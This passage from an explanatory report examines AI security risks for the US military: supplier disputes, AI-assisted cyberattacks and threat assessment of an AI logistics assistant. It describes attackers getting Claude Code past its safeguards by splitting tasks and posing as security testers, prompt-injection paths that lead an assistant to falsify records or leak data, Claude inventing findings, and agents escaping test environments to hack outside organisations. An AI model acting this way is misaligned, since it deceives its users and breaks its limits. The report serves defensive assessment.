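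Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and it found no evidence that the company could access, alter or shut down a model once DoD had deployed it. Nobody disputed that DoD could choose another supplier.

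On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the broader law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that DoD cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

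That ruling lets DoD continue to remove Claude, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) used three earlier cases to predict that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

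The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they apply different legal definitions and the majority's reasoning depends largely on future versions of Claude. A supplier with no connection to a deployed copy cannot switch it off, but it can withhold the next version or train it differently. DoD tests each new version before approving it, which should reveal many unwanted refusals, though no test can rule out a hidden backdoor in any supplier's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the main disagreement was over whether to trust the company.

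### Keeping a model available

**Using several suppliers** protects a military against a dispute with any one of them. DoD's agreements with eight other companies in May 2026 gave it alternatives to Claude, but a replacement is ready only if staff have already tested it on the same tasks with the same tools. Suppliers that rent the same data centre can still fail at the same time.

**Locally hosted copies** keep working when a link fails, and a supplier without access to them cannot withdraw them. The contract must also let the military keep using its copy if the relationship ends. In **escrow**, a third party holds the weights, software and instructions and releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing the service. This is slower than having a copy already running, and the military still needs computers and trained staff to run the model. Neither measure provides new versions,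 and neither would have kept Claude in service after DoD itself ordered its removal.

Each extra copy makes theft more likely. If every site has an independent chance q of losing the weights in a year, and a chance u of being out of service at a given moment, then with k sites

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and chance that every site is down = uᵏ.

If each site holding a copy of the model independently has a 2% chance of theft and a 5% chance of an outage, adding a second site raises the overall chance of theft from 2% to about 4% and cuts the chance of a complete outage from 5% to 0.25%. Ten sites would raise the chance of theft to about 18%, with almost no further gain in availability. Real sites often share software, so one flaw could expose or disable several at once.

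Thiergart and colleagues favour confining each set of systems that can access the weights of the most capable models to one building. A military that wants a model at every forward base cannot protect it in that way. It could keep its largest models at a few heavily guarded sites and send smaller, less valuable ones forward. Open-weight models are the extreme case of dispersal, since nobody can withdraw a copy the military has downloaded, but the enemy can download the same model. The public weights need no protection from theft, but a version trained further on secret data does.

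**Freezing a model** prevents unexpected changes, so test results remain valid as long as its software and task stay the same. But freezing preserves the model's weaknesses and gives attackers more time to find them. A military that had frozen Claude Fable 5, for example, would have missed its successor's stronger resistance to prompt injection.

According to the district court, Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one completely, so a security fix may also change how the model handles unrelated work. A military can freeze the weights while still updating the filters, permissions and other software around them. When a new version arrives, staff can run both versions on the same tasks and keep the old one available in case the new one fails. How long they should wait before switching depends on how exposed the model is to attack. An assistant that reads outside email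 needs fixes quickly, while a detector on an isolated network can usually wait for fuller testing, unless the enemy has already found a pattern that defeats it.

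## How much do attackers equipped with AI change the danger to military networks?

The attacks described so far target AI models. Attackers can also use AI to break into the ordinary computers that a military's models, data and communications depend on. There is good evidence that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets at once, but much less evidence about how often they succeed against well-defended military systems.

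### What AI adds at each stage of an intrusion

An intruder typically looks for a weakness, then writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) or tricks someone into giving up a password. The intruder then moves through the network from the first compromised computer to more valuable ones and copies data or causes damage.

AI's most visible progress has been in finding software flaws. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in long-established, essential software that spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber showed similar abilities. Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for flaws in private. Specialised military software is hard to obtain, but DoD also runs a great deal of commercial software that attackers can buy.

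Writing an exploit used to require skills that few people had. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) that AI also makes possible deepfakes and high-quality phishing messages, which are false messages meant to trick people. A password stolen this way is of limited use, however, if the account also requires a physical card to log in.

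Once inside a network, an AI agent can try stolen passwords on one system after another and work out what each password gives access to, but these attempts leave traces that defenders can look for. An isolated classified network is harder to enter, because a remote attacker first needs an insider or a tampered software package. Inside such a network, an agent that relies on a model in a distant data centre would also lose contact with that model.

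DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. This does not show that a single AI system can run a whole attack unaided.

### Attacks on record

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed public account of an AI-run intrusion. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

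The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms doing authorised tests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes per decision, one person could approve six such attacks an hour.

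Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure doesn't account for the importance of each task, and humans still chose the targets and decided when to exploit a flaw, use stolen passwords or take data. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs. The main novelty was how quickly one group could use them against many targets.

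This is strong evidence that a state-backed group has used AI in real espionage. But it comes from one company, which could see only how its own model was used and did not name the victims. It does not show that the method works against a classified military network.

GAO describes two cases from 2026, both based on industry reporting. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign and reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. In June, investigators found that an attacker had built a lab where AI agents tested malware against security products and looked for ways to avoid detection. The February case supports the experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who argue that established security controls can largely contain the threat. The June case is less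 reassuring because the attacker was using AI to try to get past one of those controls.

AI agents have also broken into organisations without anyone intending it. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* reported in September 2026 that several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had just reported its fourth such incident, which it had missed in an earlier review.

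More capable amateurs could be a problem for the military even if the best attackers improve little. According to Axios, Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber command, expects AI to strain the US strategy of constantly confronting opponents in cyberspace, which assumed a small number of sophisticated adversaries.

### Two official claims

On 10 September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the commander responsible for defending DoD's networks, said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. DefenseScoop's direct quotation from Stanton includes no starting date, count or source for the figure.

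The claim became broader as others repeated it. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post article, described a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's own ageing networks. Stanton's quoted words do not specify those networks. The number of known flaws can also rise without any increase in the number that exist, since AI may be uncovering mistakes that programmers made years ago. Some flaws may be new, though. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time.

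Stanton's main complaint, that DoD has put off maintaining its networks for three decades, does not depend on the figure. Raw Story cites a 2025 GAO review that found two of 24 Pentagon IT programmes had no strategy for managing cybersecurity risk.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the other claim. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

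An unnamed official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. The official said this did not mean the model had exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

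Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* described an authorised exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

Those conditions determine how alarming the result is. A tester who starts with an account on a classified network has already passed the barrier that stops most outsiders. Neither Warner nor the official said what access the testers started with, how many systems were involved or how much human experts helped. The test is good evidence that Mythos can find flaws quickly in sensitive systems, but poor evidence that a foreign attacker with the same model could enter them from outside.

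Experts also disagree about how unusual Anthropic's Mythos models are. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they are right, keeping Mythos from adversaries achieves less, because other models can do similar work.

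### Why minor flaws add up

Security teams often rank flaws by a severity score from 0 to 10 and fix the highest first. The score rates each flaw separately, but an attacker can combine several. One flaw might reveal the name of a maintenance account, another might let any user read that account's password, and a third might let the account install software on a server. Together, the three might give an outsider control of the server, which no single one would.

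The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. With n flaws, there are

n(n − 1)(n − 2)

ways to arrange three of them in order. A network with 100 minor flaws has 970,200 possible three-step chains. Nearly all would fail, because one step does not provide what the next one needs, and finding the exceptions used to take an expert. Stanton warned that AI now lets attackers link seemingly insignificant flaws into an effective attack. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, told the Washington Post much the same, according to Raw Story.

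Defenders can respond by mapping the routes an attacker could take to the most important systems and fixing the flaw that appears on the most routes. This blocks every route that depends on that flaw, so a flaw with a severity score of 4 can deserve attention before an isolated flaw with a score of 8.

### How much time defenders have

Companies can restrict access to their best models, but not to open-weight ones, whose safeguards users can remove. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. At that pace, open-weight models would match Mythos's spring 2026 abilities by about the end of that year.

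This is a rough guide to when those abilities will become widely available, and some attackers will get them sooner. The group in Anthropic's 2025 case used a closed model by deceiving it. CSIS reported in July 2026 that, according to most assessments, China would match the new American models in slightly less than a year, if it had not already done so.

AI leaves defenders far less time to install a software fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and build an exploit sooner. Paubox, an email-security vendor, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If attackers need 30 days after a fix is released to build an exploit, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the fix is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 42 days. Installing the fix in three days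 would then reduce the exposure to two days.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cited attackers' use of AI when it tightened patching rules for civilian agencies in June 2026. CISA's binding directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), ranks each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop reported that agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. They had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

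The directive does not bind DoD, because it covers civilian agencies and excludes national security systems and certain systems that DoD runs. It may still affect some of DoD's suppliers, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, required matching rules by the same date.

DoD could adopt the three-day deadline voluntarily, but its criteria have gaps. The deadline applies only after attackers have exploited a flaw somewhere, so it doesn't protect the first victims. The criteria also assess flaws one at a time, so agencies may postpone fixing a minor flaw that is part of a dangerous chain. Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That makes the workload manageable, provided few of the postponed flaws can be chained together.

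### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. They have the source code of their own software and a map of their own network, which an attacker has to steal or reconstruct. When a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs it. GAO reports that AI also helps defenders analyse network traffic and search large amounts of data quickly.

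The US Army is preparing to use agents for such work. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. This is only a plan, and CSIS found that the strongest results for AI-assisted defence still came from controlled tests or pilots.

Mistakes by AI agents harm defenders more than attackers. A defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a server may interrupt an operation, while an attacker whose agent invents a password loses only a few minutes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that unreliable AI therefore favours attackers who can tolerate failure and collateral damage. Defensive agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection because they read logs and files that intruders can write to.

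Researchers have not agreed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. GAO found no widely accepted way to evaluate the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI, so nobody can yet reliably measure either side's gain. The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term. This view is persuasive for DoD's older networks, because an attacker can adopt a new model in a day while a military may need months to replace old software.

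### Outages from hurried patching

A rushed fix can cause some of the same disruption as an attack. If one update in 1,000 breaks an important service, a network that installs 200 updates a month will have such a failure about once every five months. If AI multiplies the number of updates by ten, the network will have about two a month.

The NSA had an outage in November 2026, during a week when Microsoft 365 and several other large systems also failed. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

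Stanton similarly worries that a defensive agent could change a network setting and cut off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. He said he would not accept that risk from an agent whose operators did not understand its actions. He suggested rehearsing changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. GAO's policy options include requiring human approval for consequential actions and keeping rule-based tools or manual procedures ready in case the AI fails. If a fix is too risky to install immediately, administrators can sometimes disconnect the vulnerable service or restrict access to it while they test the fix.

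### Weaknesses in encryption

If encryption fails, patching cannot protect messages an adversary has already intercepted. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the cryptographic weaknesses they had reported to the US government posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), US officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption methods because of unpublished discoveries about those now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

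A military has more reason to hurry than most organisations. It keeps some secrets for decades, and an adversary can store intercepted messages until it can read them. Radios, satellites and weapons can also take years to upgrade. The digital signatures on software updates and model files also rely on encryption methods, so a serious weakness in those methods could let an attacker pass off a malicious update as genuine.

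## How is the threat to a particular AI system assessed?

A threat assessment identifies who could attack a system, what route they could take, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. Officials use it to decide whether to field the system and with what safeguards. The assessor has to study each system in the setting where it is used, because a model that is harmless in one office can be dangerous in another that gives it access to more data and tools.

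A full assessment has nine steps:

1. List the system's parts and who supplies them.
2. Name the missions that depend on it.
3. Choose plausible attackers, with their access and aims.
4. Map the paths they could take.
5. Estimate the likelihood and harm of each path as a range.
6. Test the worst paths.
7. Choose controls.
8. Record the remaining risk and who accepts it.
9. Repeat the work when the model, data, tools or threat changes.

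This section uses the invented example of an AI logistics assistant at an air base. The assistant reads and answers email from outside suppliers. It can query and edit the base's supply database, which lists spare parts and the aircraft waiting for them.

### Parts, missions and attackers

The list of parts must include much more than the model. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides an AI system into four elements: environment, platform, model and data. The assistant's environment is the base's servers and network. Its platform includes the operating system, the mail software and a connector, a small program that carries requests to the database. The model comes from a commercial developer. SAFE-AI's definition of data covers only what developers use to train and tune a model, so the assessor must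 add the emails and stock records that the assistant reads every day.

For each part, the assessor notes who supplies it, who can change it and who must secure it. Responsibility is easy to confuse when a part runs on a cloud provider's servers, because the provider and the customer each carry out some of the security measures. The list should also include security tools. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), an Army official warned that if the agents defending a network are themselves vulnerable, "that just made it worse".

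The list of missions shows how far an error could spread. The base's mechanics depend on the assistant to order parts. Planners at a distant headquarters may depend on it without knowing, if they read stock figures it has amended. For each mission, the assessor asks what would happen if the assistant gave wrong answers, leaked data or stopped working. If clerks could manage by telephone for three days, a short outage would do little harm, and the assessor can concentrate on false records and leaks.

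Plausible attackers have a reason to attack this system and a way to reach it. A foreign intelligence service that has taken over a supplier's email account can send text to the assistant, and may want to ground aircraft or learn which ones are already grounded. With more effort, it might compromise the company that writes the connector. A dishonest supplier could use email to inflate its own orders, but would probably do less harm. A disgruntled clerk can already alter the database without AI, so ordinary security checks are a better way to deal with that threat.

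### Mapping attack paths with MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Both group techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals. For example, MITRE defines "execution" as trying to run malicious code hidden in AI files or software. An attack path is a chain of techniques that leads from the attacker's first access to the final harm.

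The assessor maps three paths for the logistics assistant. In the false-records path, the intelligence service hides instructions in a supplier's email. This is indirect prompt injection, which MITRE's *Indirect* entry describes as a way to gain a foothold or target an unwitting user. The instructions make the assistant change stock figures, so parts go to the wrong base. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attackers' use of an agent's own tools in this way.

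The leak path is the attack described earlier, which makes a supply officer's assistant look up the aircraft that lack parts and send the list in its reply. The lookup matches MITRE's *AI Agent Tools*, which covers retrieving an organisation's data through an agent. The reply matches "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists among the techniques added that September.

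On the connector path, the intelligence service tampers with an update to the connector, so it does not need to send a hostile email. The connector then feeds instructions to the assistant or misuses its access to the database. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes this kind of attack.

Drawing the paths side by side shows where they overlap. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Hostile email is a chokepoint for the false-records and leak paths, so a control there would hinder both, but it would not address the connector.

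A catalogue cannot list every attack path. In September 2025, ATLAS held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that a project with industry had helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for AI agents, and that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. Because the catalogue changes this often, an assessor should note which release the map uses.

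*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats from ATLAS, a database of AI incidents and published research. It also reports several that ATLAS lacked, including ways to steal commercial language models through their query interfaces. ATLAS already had a broader entry for extracting information through such interfaces, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds. Even so, an assessor should also ask the engineers who built the system how they would attack it.

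### Estimating likelihood and harm

ATLAS helps somewhat in estimating likelihood because it grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades do not measure how often attacks happen. Armed forces keep many incidents secret, so a technique without a public case may still be in use.

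For each path, the assessor estimates the chance a that someone attempts it in a given year, the chance s that the attempt works, and the harm h if it does. The expected yearly loss is

a × s × h.

Harm needs a common unit. Here it is the aircraft-day, meaning one aircraft unable to fly for one day. A leak grounds no aircraft by itself, so the assessor asks the base commander how many lost aircraft-days would be equally bad. All the figures in this table are invented:

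| Attack path | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that it works | Harm in aircraft-days | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 25–50% | 20–40% | 100–400 | 5–80 |
| Leak | 25–50% | 40–60% | 20–100 | 2–30 |
| Connector | 5–10% | 20–50% | 200–1,000 | 2–50 |

The last column gives the product of the three low estimates and the product of the three high ones. False records score highest, followed by the connector and the leak, but the ranges overlap so much that the true order could be different. Single numbers would not show this overlap, or which estimate most needs more work. The high estimate of harm from a poisoned connector is five times the low one, and an hour with the database administrators might narrow that range considerably.

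### What red teaming can prove

Red teaming means attacking a system as an enemy would, with its owner's permission. It can prove that a weakness exists. For example, if one test email makes an AI assistant change a stock record, an enemy could falsify records the same way. A series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that the system is secure.

Under the earlier formula for independent attempts, an attack with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no successes can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The upper bound is

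1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If an attack never succeeds in 300 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the intelligence service sent 50 hostile emails, its chance of at least one success could then be as high as 39%. 300 trials without a success would therefore only just support the table's upper estimate of 40% for false records. Supporting an upper estimate of 5% would take about 2,900 trials without a success.

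The trials also have to represent the attacks the system will face. If testers send 100 slightly different versions of each of three emails, they may have run closer to three independent trials than 300. The upper bound for three trials is 63%.

The bound fails once an attacker adapts, because it applies only to attacks like those in the test. In the CAISI experiment described earlier, newly tailored attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81%. Those testing the worst paths should therefore have time to study the system, see why their attacks fail and try again. Their report should state what access they had and how long they worked. A finding that four experts with full knowledge of the design found no way in after three weeks is hard to convert into a percentage, but it is better evidence of how the system would withstand a determined enemy than 300 failed attempts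 using a fixed set of emails.

### How read-only access changes the ranking

If testing confirms that a hostile email can make the assistant falsify records, the base could give the assistant read-only access and have a clerk enter the changes it proposes. As with other limits on agents, software outside the model has to enforce this restriction, in this case through the database permissions on the assistant's account.

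False records become much less likely, though a clerk may still enter a false figure that the assistant proposes. The assessor now puts the chance that an attempt works at 4–8% and the harm at 20–100 aircraft-days, because clerks would probably notice large errors. A poisoned connector can no longer change the database, but it can still steal data or attack the server, so the estimated harm falls to 50–300 aircraft-days. Leaking data requires only read access, so the figures for that path stay the same.

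The table gives the invented yearly losses before and after the change. The last column covers the case where everyone who would have tried to falsify records tries to steal data instead.

| Attack path | Full access | Read-only access | Read-only, and attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 5–80 | 0.2–4 | 0 |
| Leak | 2–30 | 2–30 | 4–60 |
| Connector | 2–50 | 0.5–15 | 0.5–15 |
| Total | 9–160 | 2.7–49 | 4.5–75 |

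With read-only access, the leak moves from last to first in the ranking. The next control should therefore limit what the assistant can send out, for example by allowing it to return only a delivery date and an order number. Read-only access also means that a clerk must check and enter each change the assistant proposes. At 60 changes a day and two minutes each, this takes two hours a day. That seems reasonable here, but it might not be at a depot that makes thousands of changes a day.

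### An enemy who chooses the weakest point

Multiplying likelihood by harm works well for storms and engine failures but less well for attacks, because an enemy responds to precautions by looking for the weakest point. An assessor who treats the chance of each attack as fixed will therefore overestimate the benefit of a control. In the example, read-only access appears to cut the highest estimate of total loss from 160 aircraft-days to 49, but the estimate falls only to 75 if attackers switch to stealing data.

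The calculation can also understate the threat from the path that the most capable enemy would choose. An attacker chooses a path by the result of an attempt, s × h, regardless of how often others try it. If the enemy gains as much as the base loses, an attempt through the connector is worth 40–500 aircraft-days, compared with 20–160 for false records and 8–60 for the leak. The connector's yearly loss is lower than that of false records only because the assessor expects few attackers to go to the trouble of compromising a software company. An intelligence service with the money and patience to do so would start with the connector. Read-only access lowers the value of a connector attack to 10–150 aircraft-days, but it remains the enemy's best choice, even though the leak now has the highest yearly loss.

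These are good reasons not to rely on one ranking, but the multiplication is still useful. The assessor can repeat it after adding each control, assuming that attackers switch to the best remaining path. Even then, read-only access removes about half the expected loss. Enemies also may not know which path is weakest. Many attackers are opportunists who send the same email to hundreds of organisations, and for them it is sensible to estimate the chance of an attempt. A base that prepared only for the most capable enemy might spend its whole budget on the connector and leave its mailbox exposed to other attackers.

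The assessor should therefore give the commander both rankings. Where they differ, as they do here, the choice depends on whether a capable intelligence service is likely to take an interest in this base. Intelligence officers have to judge this, because testing the assistant can't determine it. A low estimate of the enemy's interest should never be the only reason for leaving a very harmful attack path open.

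### Recording the remaining risk and starting again

Residual risk is the risk left after an organisation has applied its security measures. According to Kressel and colleagues, the organisation must accept it, transfer it, ignore it or manage it by other means, such as insurance or contingency plans. Insurance does little to help a military keep operating when a system fails, for example when a squadron cannot fly, so a military mostly has to choose between accepting the risk, preparing a fallback and not using the system.

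The record for the logistics assistant could fit on one page. It would give the expected loss as 2.7–49 aircraft-days a year, or up to 75 if attackers switch, and state that nobody has tested the connector path. It would list the conditions behind those figures, such as the model version and the read-only database account, and name the person who accepts the risk. That person should have authority over the missions at risk, because a project manager under pressure to deliver the assistant has a reason to accept too much risk. In DoD, a named official accepts the risk when authorising a system, and a DoD guide adapts the department's risk process to AI.

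A change to any part of the system can make the record out of date. If the base connects the assistant to personnel files, a leak would do more harm even though the model is the same. If it fine-tunes the model on supply records, the weights may retain some of them, and Kressel and colleagues advise treating such a model as sensitive information. A new supplier, a newly published attack or a break-in at another base can also change the estimates, though assessors can learn from the break-in only if the other base reports it.

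The model itself may change most often. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Security authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer. No base could repeat the whole assessment by hand for every new model, but it would only need to repeat the tests, because the lists of missions and attackers would still be valid. Staff could run automated tests on each new version and reserve human testers for the worst attack paths. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's work on reusable tests of this kind, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots.

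### Three published methods

SAFE-AI is the most useful of three published methods for choosing controls. Its main table matches threats to AI with controls for each of the four system elements, drawn from the catalogue that US federal agencies already use. SAFE-AI also identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and supplies interview questions for assessors. For the loss or corruption of a model, for example, it recommends controls on who can access and alter the model. It warns, more plainly than most frameworks do, that these controls do not stop a malicious insider and that tampering could go unnoticed.

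SAFE-AI does not estimate likelihood or rank threats, so an assessor with a limited budget could not use it to decide whether to fix the mailbox or the connector first. It covers three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them) and leaves the others, including authorisation and monitoring, to existing guidance. It dates from April 2025, before ATLAS added many of its techniques for attacking agents.

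*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), by contrast, produces a ranking. It is designed for people who know their own system but not the research on attacks. The user chooses one attacker and answers questions about the model, the conditions that would help the attacker and the severity of different harms. A table built by experts shows which conditions each attack requires and which harms it causes. A dataset drawn from published research supplies success rates for similar attacks.

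FRAME multiplies the scores for the conditions that an attack requires, then uses logarithms to rescale the result to a feasibility score, F, between 0 and 1. It does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a printed patch. With q as the success rate from the research, the likelihood for each type is L = F × q. The final score is

S = 10 × [1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)] × I,

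with a maximum of 10. Shapira and colleagues intend I, the impact, to rise with the number and severity of the harms. The formula they print for I does the opposite, apparently by mistake. If the digital likelihood is 0.6, the physical likelihood 0.2 and the impact 0.5, the score is 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 3.4.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including a malware filter for email, a satellite communications system and a model that ranks product reviews. The systems' developers said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks, and three specialists discussed and rated the results. The specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But they had seen FRAME's answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them, and the researchers did not check the scores by attacking the systems. The dataset also has errors. A language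 model extracted the success rates from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

The rescaling is also a limitation because it scores each attack's feasibility relative to the other attacks on the list. The easiest attack can therefore receive the top feasibility score even on a well-defended system, which makes FRAME better at ranking attacks on one system than at comparing the safety of two systems. FRAME also scores each model separately, whereas the logistics assistant is dangerous because it combines a model, a mailbox and a database.

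The objection that enemies adapt also applies to FRAME. In one demonstration, Shapira and colleagues estimated the effect of retraining the review-ranking model to resist altered inputs. The score for the worst attack fell from 5.984 to 1.795, while the scores for slowing the model down or copying it did not change. A real attacker who could no longer manipulate the rankings might try to slow the model down or copy it instead.

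The Army's AI Layered Defense Framework is the simplest of the three. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) explains that it sorts AI into three layers so that programme managers do not apply heavy security to systems that need little. Layer 1 is for widely useful tools that could do limited harm if compromised. Layer 2 is for software of strategic value to fewer users, and Layer 3 is for models that the Army cannot allow anyone to compromise. Every system gets basic protection, and the higher layers add more.

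Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, wrote that the framework was still being developed. The article gives no scoring rule or threshold for assigning a system to a layer. The layers also combine the number of users with the amount of harm, although the two can vary independently. A logistics assistant that serves the whole Army would belong in Layer 1 because of its wide use, but in a higher layer because of the harm it could do. Programme managers assess their own systems, so they would have an incentive to choose the lower layer to avoid the extra cost and delay. The framework would be a quick way to decide how thorough an assessment should be if someone outside the programme checked the choice of layer.

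### Testing whole systems in the field

DoD has little experience of attacking its own AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or well-controlled settings. With SABER, DARPA is trying to build an exemplar red team for such systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme that tests autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield-like settings.

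Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the links between them. SABER's testers therefore combine physical deception, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the testers will receive different amounts of information about each system, to measure how much an attacker's access matters. The results would help assessors judge how much protection secrecy provides.

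Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two nine-month exercises, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each has four experiments, and the red team should become more effective from one to the next. The measure of its effectiveness is

R = 1/(w₁P + w₂T + w₃C),

where P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and the weights w add up to one. The goal is for R to be 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

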